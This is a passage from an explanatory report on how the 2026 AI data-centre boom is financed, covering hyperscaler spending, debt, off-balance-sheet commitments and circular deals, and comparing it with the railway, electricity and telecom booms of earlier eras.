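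When AI shares fell in July 2026, banks issued margin calls and the fund had to sell most of its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel. It lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. These figures imply a gain of about 439% in the first half of the year. An investor who put in $100 at the start of the year had $188.50 by the end of September, but one who put in $100 at the end of June had $35. A fund can therefore report an excellent year even if its clients lost money overall, which can happen if most of them invested late.

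Leverage makes the record hard to interpret. If a fund borrows $3 for every $1 of its own and the shares it holds rise by 110%, it gains about 440% before interest. A continuing boom in data centres was also enough to lift the shares Aschenbrenner's fund held, so the gains are weak evidence that AGI is near. The July loss is equally weak evidence that it isn't. Aschenbrenner promised investors a more careful approach after July, but by November he was considering a return to leveraged trading, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

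Luck is hard to rule out with so few cases. If 1,000 funds each had an even chance of beating the market each year, about 31 would do so five years in a row by luck alone. Those funds would attract most of the attention, and their managers would probably have an explanation for their success.

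## Financial records of how AI construction is paid for

Until 2025 the hyperscalers paid for most AI construction with cash from their other businesses. In 2026 spending exceeded that cash at most of the largest builders, and the industry turned to bonds, private loans, leases and new shares. Under accounting rules, some of the resulting obligations count as debt immediately and others only years later, so estimates of what AI companies owe differ by trillions of dollars.

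### Spending has outgrown cash flow

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald calculates that this was 84% more than a year earlier, and equal to 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. Free cash flow is the cash from operations left after capital expenditure, and dividends and share buybacks have to come out of it. The four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026.

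The table combines Fitzgerald's figures for spending plans with the quarterly cash flows in *五家科技巨头财报出炉* (王馨霖, 2026), published on the Chinese news site CNR.

| Company | Capex, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | 2026 capex plan in January | 2026 capex plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
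| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The capex figures for Amazon and Microsoft include finance leases, which work much like buying equipment on credit. Free cash flow usually leaves these leases out, so a company that leases its chips reports a higher figure than one that buys them.

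One bad quarter means little by itself. Alphabet's shortfall would have been less than half as large without a $5.2 billion European Union fine, and the company also built up a stock of its own AI chips to sell. Amazon's position is harder to dismiss, because its free cash flow over twelve months fell from about +$15 billion to −$42 billion. The ratings agency S&P expects negative cash flow at six hyperscalers (these four, Oracle and SpaceX) in both 2026 and 2027, and a recovery only by 2029.

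Spending is still rising. To meet its plan, Meta has to spend at least $49 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, 41% more than in the third. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027.

Two 2025 forecasts cited in the Bank of England's *All chips in!* already look low. McKinsey, a consulting firm, estimated that data centres for AI would need $5.2 trillion of capital expenditure by 2030. Morgan Stanley expected $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, with $1.5 trillion coming from outside investors and lenders, including $800 billion from private credit. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle alone will have spent $2.2 trillion by the end of 2027. They would pass Morgan Stanley's total in 2028 even if they cut spending to its 2026 level.

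### How much the industry borrowed in 2026

Estimates of AI borrowing in 2026 range from $228 billion to more than $680 billion, mostly because they cover different borrowers. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) collects several, and Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank of England's estimate.

| New debt in 2026 | What the figure counts |
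|---|---|
| $228–296 billion | Bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle |
| Over $305 billion | Bonds from hyperscalers over the whole year (Bank of England) |
| About $368 billion | AI-related bonds with investment-grade ratings, meaning a low risk of default |
| $599 billion | A market estimate of all AI-related debt |
| Over $680 billion | Debt for advanced computing up to October (Federal Reserve) |

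The Federal Reserve's figure covers public bond sales and bonds sold privately to large institutions that can resell them. It leaves out loans that borrowers negotiate directly with a few lenders, as in much of private credit, so actual borrowing must be higher.

According to the Bank of England, hyperscalers' bonds make up about 8% of the investment-grade total worldwide and are at more than double their 2025 level. The Federal Reserve finds that advanced computing accounts for about 31% of investment-grade borrowing, up from less than 6% in 2023 (Lichtenberg 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). The Fed's figure is higher partly because it excludes bonds from banks and other financial companies and includes AI borrowers other than hyperscalers.

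Oracle and SpaceX account for some of the bonds. The other companies have positive free cash flow over the year as a whole but are still borrowing heavily, partly because they also have dividends, buybacks and old debts to pay. The hyperscalers are probably also borrowing ahead of an even more expensive 2027.

### Promises that don't yet count as debt

Under US accounting rules, a company that signs a fifteen-year lease on an unfinished data centre does not record the lease on its balance sheet until the building goes into use. A company can also promise to buy electricity or chips for years without recording a debt. Three central banks added up such promises in November 2026.

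| Central bank | Total | Companies | Does it include existing debt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Over $3 trillion | Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | No |
| European Central Bank | Over $4 trillion | The same seven and Anthropic | No |
| Bank of England | Just over $4 trillion | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX | Yes |

The Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) both give a figure of $4 trillion, but they measure different things. The Bank of England's figure includes bonds the companies have already sold, along with leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the six companies. The ECB's figure counts only off-balance-sheet items, as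 of the second quarter.

The Federal Reserve's total consists of more than $1 trillion in leases that haven't started and more than $2 trillion in take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer must pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. A residual value guarantee is a promise to make up the difference if an asset later sells for less than an agreed amount. For comparison, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr expects the seven companies' ordinary debt to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026.

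These totals are not forecasts of losses. A company that pays rent gets the use of a building, and a guarantee costs nothing if the asset keeps its value. The Federal Reserve adds up future payments without discounting them. At a discount rate of 6%, $100 billion owed in equal instalments over fifteen years is worth only about $65 billion today. Some of the promises are between companies in the same sample. If Anthropic commits to buying computing power from Amazon, the ECB's total rises, but Amazon expects to receive the money.

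Even so, the commitments limit how quickly companies could cut back. Fitzgerald reports that Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that hadn't begun. The purchase commitments alone equal more than four years of Alphabet's capital expenditure at the 2026 rate.

### How a data-centre vehicle works

Many of the leases are with special purpose vehicles, companies that exist to own a single project. One of the best known owns Hyperion, a $27 billion data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana. According to Lichtenberg, the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80% of the joint venture behind it, which kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet. Meta owns the other 20% and will start paying rent in 2029. Until then, lease accounting rules also keep its rent commitment off the balance sheet.

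The venture's bonds were rated A+, well within investment grade, but yielded 6.58%, about 1.75 percentage points more than thirty-year US government bonds yielded at the start of 2026. The ECB suspects that bond investors don't fully trust the ratings of AI debt. The gap is consistent with this, although investors may also have wanted extra return for an unfamiliar kind of bond.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows who bears the risk. Suppose a financing vehicle builds a data centre for $10 billion, using $2 billion from its owners and $8 billion from lenders. A technology company leases the data centre for five years, with an option to renew. The company also guarantees that the building will be worth at least $6.5 billion when the lease ends, the amount the vehicle will still owe.

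While the lease lasts, the vehicle records the rent as revenue and uses it to pay the lenders. The technology company records five years of rent as a liability once the building opens, but it records little or nothing for the guarantee if it doesn't expect to pay. Suppose demand for AI disappoints, the company leaves after five years, and the building sells for $4 billion. The company pays $2.5 billion under its guarantee, the lenders get all their money back, and the owners lose their $2 billion.

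The lenders were relying on the technology company's credit all along, much as if they had bought its bonds. The ECB calls such commitments "debt-like in economic terms". It warns that if earnings disappointed, the debt would gradually move onto the hyperscalers' balance sheets and hurt their credit ratings just when they were short of money.

Without a guarantee, a lender depends much more on what the assets are worth, and chips don't last long. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest goes on data centres, which have lives of seven to forty years. If a vehicle borrowed $10 billion to buy assets in the same proportions and repaid it in equal parts over fifteen years, it would still owe $6 billion after six years. By then the $6.5 billion of equipment would have reached the end of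 its expected life, and the $3.5 billion of buildings would be worth $2.45 billion if they lost value evenly over twenty years. If the tenant left at that point and the equipment was worth nothing, the assets would cover about 41% of the debt.

A lender can avoid this by limiting the equipment loan to the equipment's useful life, or by requiring a tenant to commit to rent for all fifteen years, which leaves the tenant with the risk that the chips go out of date. The mismatch is most dangerous when a small developer borrows for longer than its customer has agreed to stay.

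### Who lent the money

The Federal Reserve found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds hold the riskier slices of the data-centre debt. These holders include business development companies, American funds that raise money from investors and lend it mainly to smaller businesses. 樊 reports that these funds' prices have fallen, that funds are restricting withdrawals, and that investors are taking out more money than they put in. If this continues, data-centre developers will find it harder to replace loans that fall due.

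The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure, but this includes lending to electricity companies and to technology giants that could survive a severe slump. It also includes lending to private credit funds, so banks indirectly finance some loans they didn't make. The ECB thinks that euro-area banks have little direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but could suffer through their links with other lenders.

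Barr worries that nobody can see where the losses would fall, which "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts". A fund manager who doesn't know which lenders own bad data-centre loans may sell the shares and bonds of every lender. The Bank of England similarly calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

### A circular deal, step by step

Nvidia owns stakes in CoreWeave, one of its customers, and in OpenAI. A deal among the three could work as follows, again with invented numbers.

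Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion for new shares. OpenAI then signs a contract to pay CoreWeave $4 billion a year for five years. CoreWeave shows the contract to lenders, borrows $12 billion and spends it on Nvidia chips, which cost Nvidia $4.8 billion to make.

| Event | Nvidia's accounts | CoreWeave's accounts | OpenAI's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | $10 billion of cash becomes a $10 billion stake | No change | $10 billion of cash from shareholders, none of it revenue |
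| Chip purchase | $12 billion of revenue and $7.2 billion of profit | $12 billion of chips and $12 billion of debt | No change |
| Each year of the contract | No change | $4 billion of revenue, less $2.4 billion for wear on the chips, interest and running costs | $4 billion of costs |

Nvidia delivers real chips and CoreWeave provides real computing power, and nothing in the arrangement is improper. But Nvidia's $10 billion is enough to cover OpenAI's payments for two and a half years, and during that time CoreWeave's revenue is weak evidence that anyone outside the arrangement wants its service. The ECB argues that such deals "inflate the expected revenues" of the chipmaker and the service provider, because the demand they report depends partly on their own financing.

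If OpenAI's customers pay enough to cover the remaining $10 billion, Nvidia keeps its profit on the chips and may also gain on its shares. But if OpenAI runs out of money after two and a half years and can't raise more, CoreWeave will have received only $10 billion. Assuming CoreWeave has repaid its loan evenly, it still owes $6 billion, and it values its chips, now halfway through their lives, at the same amount. If other customers will rent the chips only at half the price, CoreWeave will earn $5 billion over the rest of the chips' lives, which is too little to repay the loan even before the cost of electricity and interest.

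Nvidia's stake in OpenAI is now worth little or nothing. Nvidia paid out $14.8 billion for the shares and the chips and got back $12 billion, so it lost $2.8 billion on a deal for which it first reported a profit of $7.2 billion. It has also lost a customer, and its other customers are probably ordering less.

Guarantees can add to the loss. According to 樊, chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of chips that borrowers pledge as collateral. If Nvidia had promised that CoreWeave's chips would sell for $6 billion at this point and they sold for $2 billion, it would owe another $4 billion. Chips are most likely to sell for low prices when demand for AI is weak, so Nvidia would have to pay when its own sales were falling.

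### How the labs affect other companies' profits

The AI labs are the weakest point in many of these arrangements, because other companies have borrowed against payments that a lab can make only if its revenue grows quickly or investors keep funding it. The labs' valuations also affect their shareholders' reported profits. Alphabet and Amazon record changes in the value of their Anthropic stakes as "other income". If a cloud company owns 10% of a lab whose valuation rises from $300 billion to $500 billion when new investors buy shares, it reports a gain of $20 billion, although it hasn't sold anything and has no more cash to spend on data centres.

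These gains can reverse. Alphabet's net profit fell by about 25% in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because shares it owned in other companies lost value, while its cloud revenue more than doubled. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 tightens the link between share values and owners' profits, because its shares are now revalued every trading day. A listing also lets a lab raise money by selling new shares, but when an early investor sells existing shares, the money goes to that investor.

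### Do share prices and borrowing costs change spending?

If the loop between share prices and investment is strong, companies should cut their investment plans after their shares fall or borrowing gets more expensive. The largest companies showed little sign of this in 2026. AI shares fell in July and bond yields rose until early October, but between July and October the four companies' combined plan for the year narrowed only slightly, from $720–745 billion to $720–740 billion. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

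The clearest link runs from spending plans to share prices. Meta's shares fell 7% after it raised its minimum spending for 2026, even though its revenue and adjusted earnings had beaten forecasts (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Alphabet's shares fell 12.6%, their largest one-day fall ever, just after it said that its spending would increase significantly in 2027. But Google's advertising revenue had also disappointed investors, so we can't attribute all of that fall to spending. Amazon's shares fell nearly 7% in late trading after it promised to spend more.

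In the standard version of the loop, investors reward companies for spending, which encourages them to spend more. By October, investors were often punishing the companies that spent, though they still rewarded some of those companies' suppliers. If this lasts, it should eventually slow construction.

But a few months is too short to see the effect. Companies order chips and sign leases long in advance, and they had already committed most of their 2026 spending by October. Their plans for 2027 will be a better test. In October, Meta declined to give a figure for 2027 but said it expected to keep "investing aggressively".

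A very rough calculation suggests how strong the loop has been over a longer period. By Goldman Sachs's figures, AI-related companies gained about $27 trillion in market value between the launch of ChatGPT and July 2026. The yearly capital expenditure of the five largest hyperscalers rose by about $600 billion between 2022 and 2026. Even if higher share prices caused that entire increase, each dollar of added market value led to only about 2.2 cents of yearly investment. If, as assumed earlier, each dollar of yearly investment adds $10 of market value, the loop would turn a $1 trillion rise in share prices into about $1.3 trillion. Replacing the $600 billion increase with the roughly $1 trillion that the world invested in AI in 2026 raises that result to about $1.6 trillion.

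These figures are probably too high, since companies would have built many data centres anyway as AI improved. But they cover a boom, and the loop could be stronger in a slump because lenders can force weak borrowers to sell.

Higher borrowing costs also matter far less to a hyperscaler than to a developer. An extra percentage point on $305 billion of new bonds costs about $3 billion a year, or 0.4% of what the four largest companies plan to spend in 2026. But a developer with $8 billion of debt on a $10 billion data centre that earns $800 million a year before interest would make $160 million a year at an interest rate of 8%, $80 million at 9% and nothing at 10%.

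Any effect of borrowing costs should therefore appear first among small developers and companies that rent out chips. The Bank of England reports that lower-rated AI borrowers are paying a higher premium over safe bonds than before. The Federal Reserve found that this premium rose only slightly for high-yield borrowers in general and hardly at all for investment-grade companies. In late 2026 the loop was probably weak for Microsoft and Amazon and much stronger for companies that have to borrow for each new building.

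Meta is moving a little closer to the second group. It still has more than $82 billion in cash and securities, but Phillips notes that it is creating a new class of shares, which would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. After a 7% fall in the share price, Meta has to sell about 7.5% more shares to raise the same amount.

### The case that the financing is sound

Defenders of the boom point out that earnings have grown about as fast as investors expected. The ratio of American share prices to expected profits reportedly fell over the year to November 2026 because analysts raised their profit forecasts. Cloud revenue in the third quarter grew by 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google. Microsoft's customers had signed contracts for $677 billion of future business, 73% more than a year earlier.

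The three cloud businesses together earned about $39 billion more revenue than in the same quarter of 2025, or $157 billion at a yearly rate. Their owners plan to spend roughly $590 billion on capital projects in 2026. If they divide that money among types of assets as Alphabet does, and buildings last twenty years, depreciation will be about $74 billion a year. A 10% return for investors adds $59 billion. The extra revenue would cover both and leave $24 billion for electricity, staff and other running costs, which is not much for a business of this size.

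If the servers last four years instead of six, the cost of wear and tear rises to $106 billion, and the extra revenue no longer covers even that cost plus the investors' return. The comparison understates the profitability of AI spending in some ways, because part of the spending pays for Amazon's warehouses and for AI that the companies use themselves, and some of the new data centres haven't opened yet. It also overstates profitability in other ways, because some of Google's growth came from selling its own chips, which brings in money only once, and some customers are labs that pay their cloud bills with investors' money.

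Defenders of circular financing argue that suppliers have long helped their customers to buy. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and the demand for cars is still real. A chipmaker may also know better than a bank which of its customers will succeed.

This is a good answer to the charge that the deals are a trick, but Nvidia's risks are more concentrated than a carmaker's. A carmaker lends to huge numbers of people in different jobs and towns, so if one can't pay, the others usually still can. Nvidia's largest customers are few, sell similar services, and in some cases are each other's customers. If demand for AI fell well short of forecasts, many of them would get into trouble together, and Nvidia would lose sales as well as money on its investments and guarantees in the same year.

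## Evidence from earlier technology booms

Like the companies building AI, those building some earlier technologies spent more than they earned or borrowed from their suppliers. The table compares three earlier booms. In each, people used much more of the technology after share prices crashed, but most investors who had bought near the peak did badly.

| | British railways, 1840s | US electricity and radio, 1920s | US telecoms and internet, 1996–2002 |
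|---|---|---|---|
| Peak yearly investment | About 7% of GDP | About 1% of GDP (electric utilities) | About 1.2% of GDP |
| Rise in share prices | Doubled, 1843–45 | Radio Corporation of America (RCA) rose almost fivefold in 1928 | Nasdaq rose almost fivefold, 1996–2000 |
| Fall in share prices | About two-thirds by 1850 | Almost 90% for utilities and 98% for RCA by 1932 | 78% for the Nasdaq by October 2002 |
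| Main sources of money | Shares paid for in instalments | Bonds and layers of holding companies | Bonds, bank loans and loans from suppliers |
| Investment afterwards | Fell by about three-quarters by the early 1850s; next boom in the 1860s | Fell by over 80% by 1933; recovered after the Second World War | Fell by about a third by 2002; stayed below its peak for over five years |
| Who lost most | Shareholders | Holding companies' shareholders and bondholders | Shareholders, bondholders, suppliers and workers |
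| Use of the technology | Passenger journeys more than doubled, 1845–50 | Electricity output passed its 1929 level by 1935 | Caught up with much of the fibre in the mid to late 2000s |

### Britain's railways

Railway companies' profits improved in the early 1840s, and investors assumed they would keep improving. The history website *Railway Mania* treats this short-sightedness as the main cause of the boom. In 1845 Parliament authorised about 3,000 miles of track, roughly as much as in the previous fifteen years combined, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*.

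Investors could pay a small deposit on a share and the rest in instalments as construction went on. If someone had paid £5 towards a £50 share and the fully paid share rose to £55, the part-paid one would sell for £10, doubling the owner's money. If the price fell instead, the owner would still owe £45.

Railway companies called in much of this money after the crash, so railway investment peaked around 1847, two years after share prices, at half of all investment in the British economy. The mathematician Odlyzko puts total spending during the mania at 15–20% of a year's GDP. A rise in AI spending in the year or two after AI shares fall wouldn't show that the industry has escaped a bust.

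The economic historians Gareth Campbell and John Turner doubt the usual explanation for what went wrong in the British Railway Mania, which blames foolish investors and bad managers. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (2012) questions the idea that amateurs drove the boom. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* describes how established railways built new routes and merged with other companies to defend their positions against rivals. Each company's decision could be sensible even though shareholders as a group lost a great deal, much as in the AI investment race described earlier.

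In *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, Campbell and Turner (2010) also tested Pástor and Veronesi's theory that rational investors could produce such a rise and fall. They used a daily index of railway shares and found little evidence for the theory.

Britain's railway network roughly tripled in length between 1843 and 1850, and passengers filled the trains. Several lines often competed for the same traffic, though, and dividends fell. The railways were useful almost at once but not profitable enough to justify what investors had paid.

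### Electricity and radio in the 1920s

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026, March draft) puts spending on American electrification at about 1.1% of GDP a year between 1905 and 1925. Much of the construction therefore came before the stock market boom of the late 1920s.

Electric utilities had reliable customers, so lenders were willing to finance them and the holding companies that controlled them. Suppose a utility with $100 million of assets has $60 million of bonds and $40 million of shares. A holding company buys all the shares with $24 million from bondholders and $16 million from its own shareholders. A second holding company then buys all of the first one's shares with $9.6 million of borrowed money and $6.4 million from its own shareholders. If the utility's assets lose 6.4% of their value, the shareholders at the top lose everything. Samuel Insull's utility empire,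 which used layers like these, collapsed in 1932, and Congress restricted such structures in 1935.

Shares in RCA, the leading radio company, rose from $85 to $420 during 1928, although the company had never paid a dividend. They later lost nearly all their value, even though investors were right that radio would spread. About 40% of American homes had a set in 1930, and more than 80% had one in 1940, despite the Depression.

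The 1920s electricity boom is the hardest case to learn from, because bank failures and the collapse of the wider economy probably did more damage than overbuilding. Electricity output fell by only about 14% between 1929 and 1932, so utilities had not built far more than customers could use. The period is better evidence about layered debt than about investment in electricity.

### The telecommunications boom

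The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone markets to competition while fibre optics, wireless networks and dial-up internet were improving quickly. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), a Richmond Fed study, describes what followed. Inflation-adjusted investment in communications equipment more than doubled in four years. Share prices and employment in the industry also rose, and then all three fell (O'Trakoun, 2025, *Seeing Double*).

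The companies badly overestimated demand. People in the industry often repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic grows eightfold if it doubles yearly and almost 2,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days. A company that planned for the faster rate would build far too much, even though traffic really was growing quickly.

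Much of the money came from lenders. Telecom companies' share of new American high-yield bonds rose from about 15% in 1997 towards half in 2000. Many of the new carriers had business plans but few customers, so they had little income when they could no longer borrow.

Telecom equipment makers also lent money to their customers. By late 2000 Lucent, one of the largest, had promised up to $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, about a quarter of its yearly revenue. One borrower, the wireless carrier Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. Lucent lost a customer and much of the money it had lent Winstar, while its other customers were cutting orders. Lucent's shares lost about 99% of their value between late 1999 and October 2002.

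Carriers also made the boom look bigger by swapping and leasing network capacity. Suppose three carriers each build 5,000 miles of cable on different routes and give each other access. Each can advertise a 15,000-mile network, so the advertised total is 45,000 miles although only 15,000 exist. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the miles that carriers owned from those they shared, and finds excessive expansion only in the swaps and leases. Some companies also recorded swaps as revenue, which misled investors about demand.

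Global Crossing, which had built an international fibre network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, during the telecoms bust. WorldCom, which had hidden billions of dollars of costs, followed in July. That month Michael Powell, chair of the Federal Communications Commission, told the Senate that the telecoms industry had lost nearly 500,000 jobs and about $2 trillion in market value.

*A Look Back At Tech Spending By Big Biz* (McCarthy, 2003) found that communications equipment played a much larger part in the national investment bust than its size would suggest. More generally, industries that had invested most during the boom cut investment most during the bust. They may have done so because they already owned more equipment than they needed and could stop buying until demand caught up or the equipment wore out.

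### What happened to the unused fibre

In June 2001 about 95% of fibre-optic lines were idle, and the price of bandwidth was on course to fall by as much as 60% that year, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. The 95% figure overstates the waste, because extra strands of glass cost little once a company has paid to dig a trench, so it makes sense to lay more than it needs. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* explains that carriers also need capacity for peak periods, and generally want to add more when peak use reaches 70%.

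Digging up the same streets repeatedly to lay cable is harder to justify. The Richmond Fed writer Gerena quotes a consultant who remembered companies in Washington laying cable "next to what was put there last month". The city's mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on digging.

If traffic doubled every year and each strand of fibre carried a fixed amount of data, a network that was 5% full would fill up in a little over four years, which would have been late 2005. Google was looking for unused fibre that year. But better equipment let each strand carry far more data, so the surplus lasted longer.

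Bankruptcy made the networks cheap to use. Global Crossing had listed assets of more than $22 billion when it failed. In 2003 a Singaporean company paid $250 million for 61.5% of it, which valued the whole business at about $407 million. A 10% return on $22 billion requires $2.2 billion of profit a year, while the same return on $407 million requires only $41 million. The new owner could therefore charge prices that would have ruined the old one, and low prices encouraged people to use the internet more.

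In 2002 the Los Angeles Times' *A Pause, Then Big Growth for Telecom* called the bust "a perfectly normal shakeout" and predicted that the industry's revenue would double in four years. The article was right that the technology had a great future, but American telecom revenue barely grew over those four years because prices fell as traffic rose. When people say that demand caught up with the fibre, they usually mean traffic, which earned very little for those who had laid it.

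### The argument that bubbles are useful

Some writers think society gains from investors' losses in technology booms. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez argues that each technological revolution begins with a speculative period, in which investors fund competing networks and untested companies. After a crash, she argues, established companies and governments use what was built during the boom to spread the technology through the economy.

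William Janeway, a venture capitalist and economist, argues in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012) that nobody can calculate the return on truly new technology, so investors who insist on a calculation won't fund it. The money comes instead from governments and from speculators during bubbles. Janeway's case is stronger for bubbles in shares than in bank lending, because a shareholder's loss doesn't force a bank to stop lending to everyone else.

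*Boom* (2024), by Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, emphasises how booms coordinate investment. A data centre is worth little without chips, electricity and software to run on it. Each supplier might wait for the others to invest first, but if they all share an exaggerated optimism, they build at the same time.

Some evidence suggests that booms fund better start-ups as well as worse ones. In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that American start-ups first funded in hot markets were more likely to fail. But the ones that reached the stock market were worth more than those first funded in quieter times, and produced more patents and more influential ones. This fits the idea that investors take bigger risks in a boom, but it doesn't show that the successes were worth the cost of the failures.

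*Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (2022), by Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, examined American patents since the 1920s and found that share prices react more strongly to a new patent during a bubble. That helps to explain why companies innovate more in bubbles, but the stronger reaction may reflect investors' excitement rather than better inventions.

National productivity figures are also inconclusive. American labour productivity grew by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, roughly twice the rate of the previous two decades, according to Advisor Perspectives' *The AI Bubble’s Shaky Math* (2025). Much of this improvement came while the bubble was still growing, and cheaper computers might have produced it without the bubble.

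The main objection is that society could often have had the same infrastructure later for less. A company that spends $10 billion on a network nobody needs for five years could instead have invested about $7.1 billion at 7% and had $10 billion when the network was needed. Equipment would probably also have become cheaper by then. Building early is worthwhile only if the experiments it makes possible are worth more than this saving of at least $2.9 billion.

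Recessions add to the damage from a bust, and much of it falls on people who never bought the shares. After 2000 the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1%, which reduced the harm. Ara's *ECB experts warn that the AI bubble is close to bursting* reports that economists at the European Central Bank see much less room for a policy response now.

A crash might also help direct money to better uses. Croucher argues that more selective investors could shift it from speculative construction to AI applications that pay for themselves, but concedes that a long slump could also deprive promising start-ups of funding. The productive-bubble argument is therefore most convincing when shareholders bear the losses and the assets last long enough for others to use them, but neither condition clearly holds for AI.

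### How large the AI boom is by comparison

The research firm TS Lombard expects American AI investment to reach about 2% of GDP in 2026 (Roeloffs, 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*). That is well above the telecoms peak but less than a third of the British railway peak.

In the September version of the paper, Van Nieuwerburgh projects that AI infrastructure investment will average 3.63% of GDP a year between 2025 and 2032, or $10.3 trillion in total. Investment in American railways averaged 2.24% from 1870 to 1890, and investment in telecoms averaged 1.10% from 1996 to 2003, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). But the March draft gave 0.8% for telecoms and 2.8% for AI, so these estimates are far from settled.

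Van Nieuwerburgh acknowledges that the historical figures are calculated on different bases, and that the railway estimate excludes locomotives and rolling stock. The AI estimate includes the computing equipment inside data centres, which makes up about two-thirds of their cost. Without that equipment, AI's share would be about 1.2% of GDP, compared with 2.24% for the railways.

Announced plans also overstate how much is built in a boom. About a third of the railway mileage that Britain's Parliament authorised in the mid-1840s was never built. In Van Nieuwerburgh's central scenario, 43% of the data-centre capacity considered is never completed.

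### How AI differs from railways and fibre

Chips lose value much faster than railway track or optical fibre. If demand took five years to catch up and assets lost value evenly over their lives, fibre that lasts 25 years would keep 80% of its value, while Alphabet's mix of equipment and buildings would keep only about 37%. A future owner would get buildings and power connections but would have to replace most of the computers. Telecom companies also bought switches and other equipment that quickly became outdated, so the real difference is smaller.

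However, a surplus disappears faster when equipment wears out quickly. Suppose an industry has 20% more equipment than it needs. If 4% wears out each year, the industry can go about four and a half years without buying any. If 25% wears out each year, it must start buying again within the first year. An AI bust could therefore leave less usable equipment behind than the telecoms bust did, but it could also be shorter if customers still wanted the services and lenders were willing to fund new purchases.

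The largest AI builders are also much stronger financially than the telecom newcomers were. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet have profitable businesses that could survive years of disappointing AI revenue. This protects their lenders more than their shareholders, because a company with an established business can still overbuild, as British railways did to keep out rivals. Smaller AI developers look more like the telecom newcomers. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates in a March draft that debt often pays for 70–80% of data-centre buildings and their power supply, although the hyperscalers have much less debt.

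Demand is the most important difference in AI's favour. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) estimates that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. Revenue would have to grow by 64% a year, or about 2.7-fold in total, to cover the cost of the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years. If it grew by only 30% a year, it would cover about 63% of that cost. AI companies haven't yet built far more capacity than their customers are paying for, but their commitments will lead them to do so unless revenue grows very quickly.

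Unused chips would be easier to notice than unused fibre, because data centres cost a lot to run and operators can see at once whether customers are using them. But high use today is a poor guide to prices in a few years. If better chips cut the cost of AI services, owners of older chips could lose money, as many fibre owners did, even with their chips in heavy use.

Advisor Perspectives judges AI's productivity gains so far to be smaller than the internet's, and the danger to the economy greater. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that heavy investment in technologies of this kind typically comes before measurable productivity gains. AI's gains may therefore still arrive, but investors can't yet tell whether they are delayed or won't come at all.

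The economy may also depend more on AI construction than it did on the internet boom. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) attributes nearly 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025 to AI investment. The true contribution was smaller, because the United States imports much of the equipment, and imports don't add to GDP. For the same reason, a cut in AI spending would reduce American GDP by less than the amount of the cut.

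### Booms that people forget

Historians and journalists write more about spectacular crashes than about investments that paid off, so famous cases can make a bust look inevitable. Few people discussing AI mention Britain's railway boom of the 1830s, which was about half the size of the one in the 1840s. Share prices collapsed in the 1830s too, but investment continued, prices recovered, and by Odlyzko's account investors earned above-market returns.

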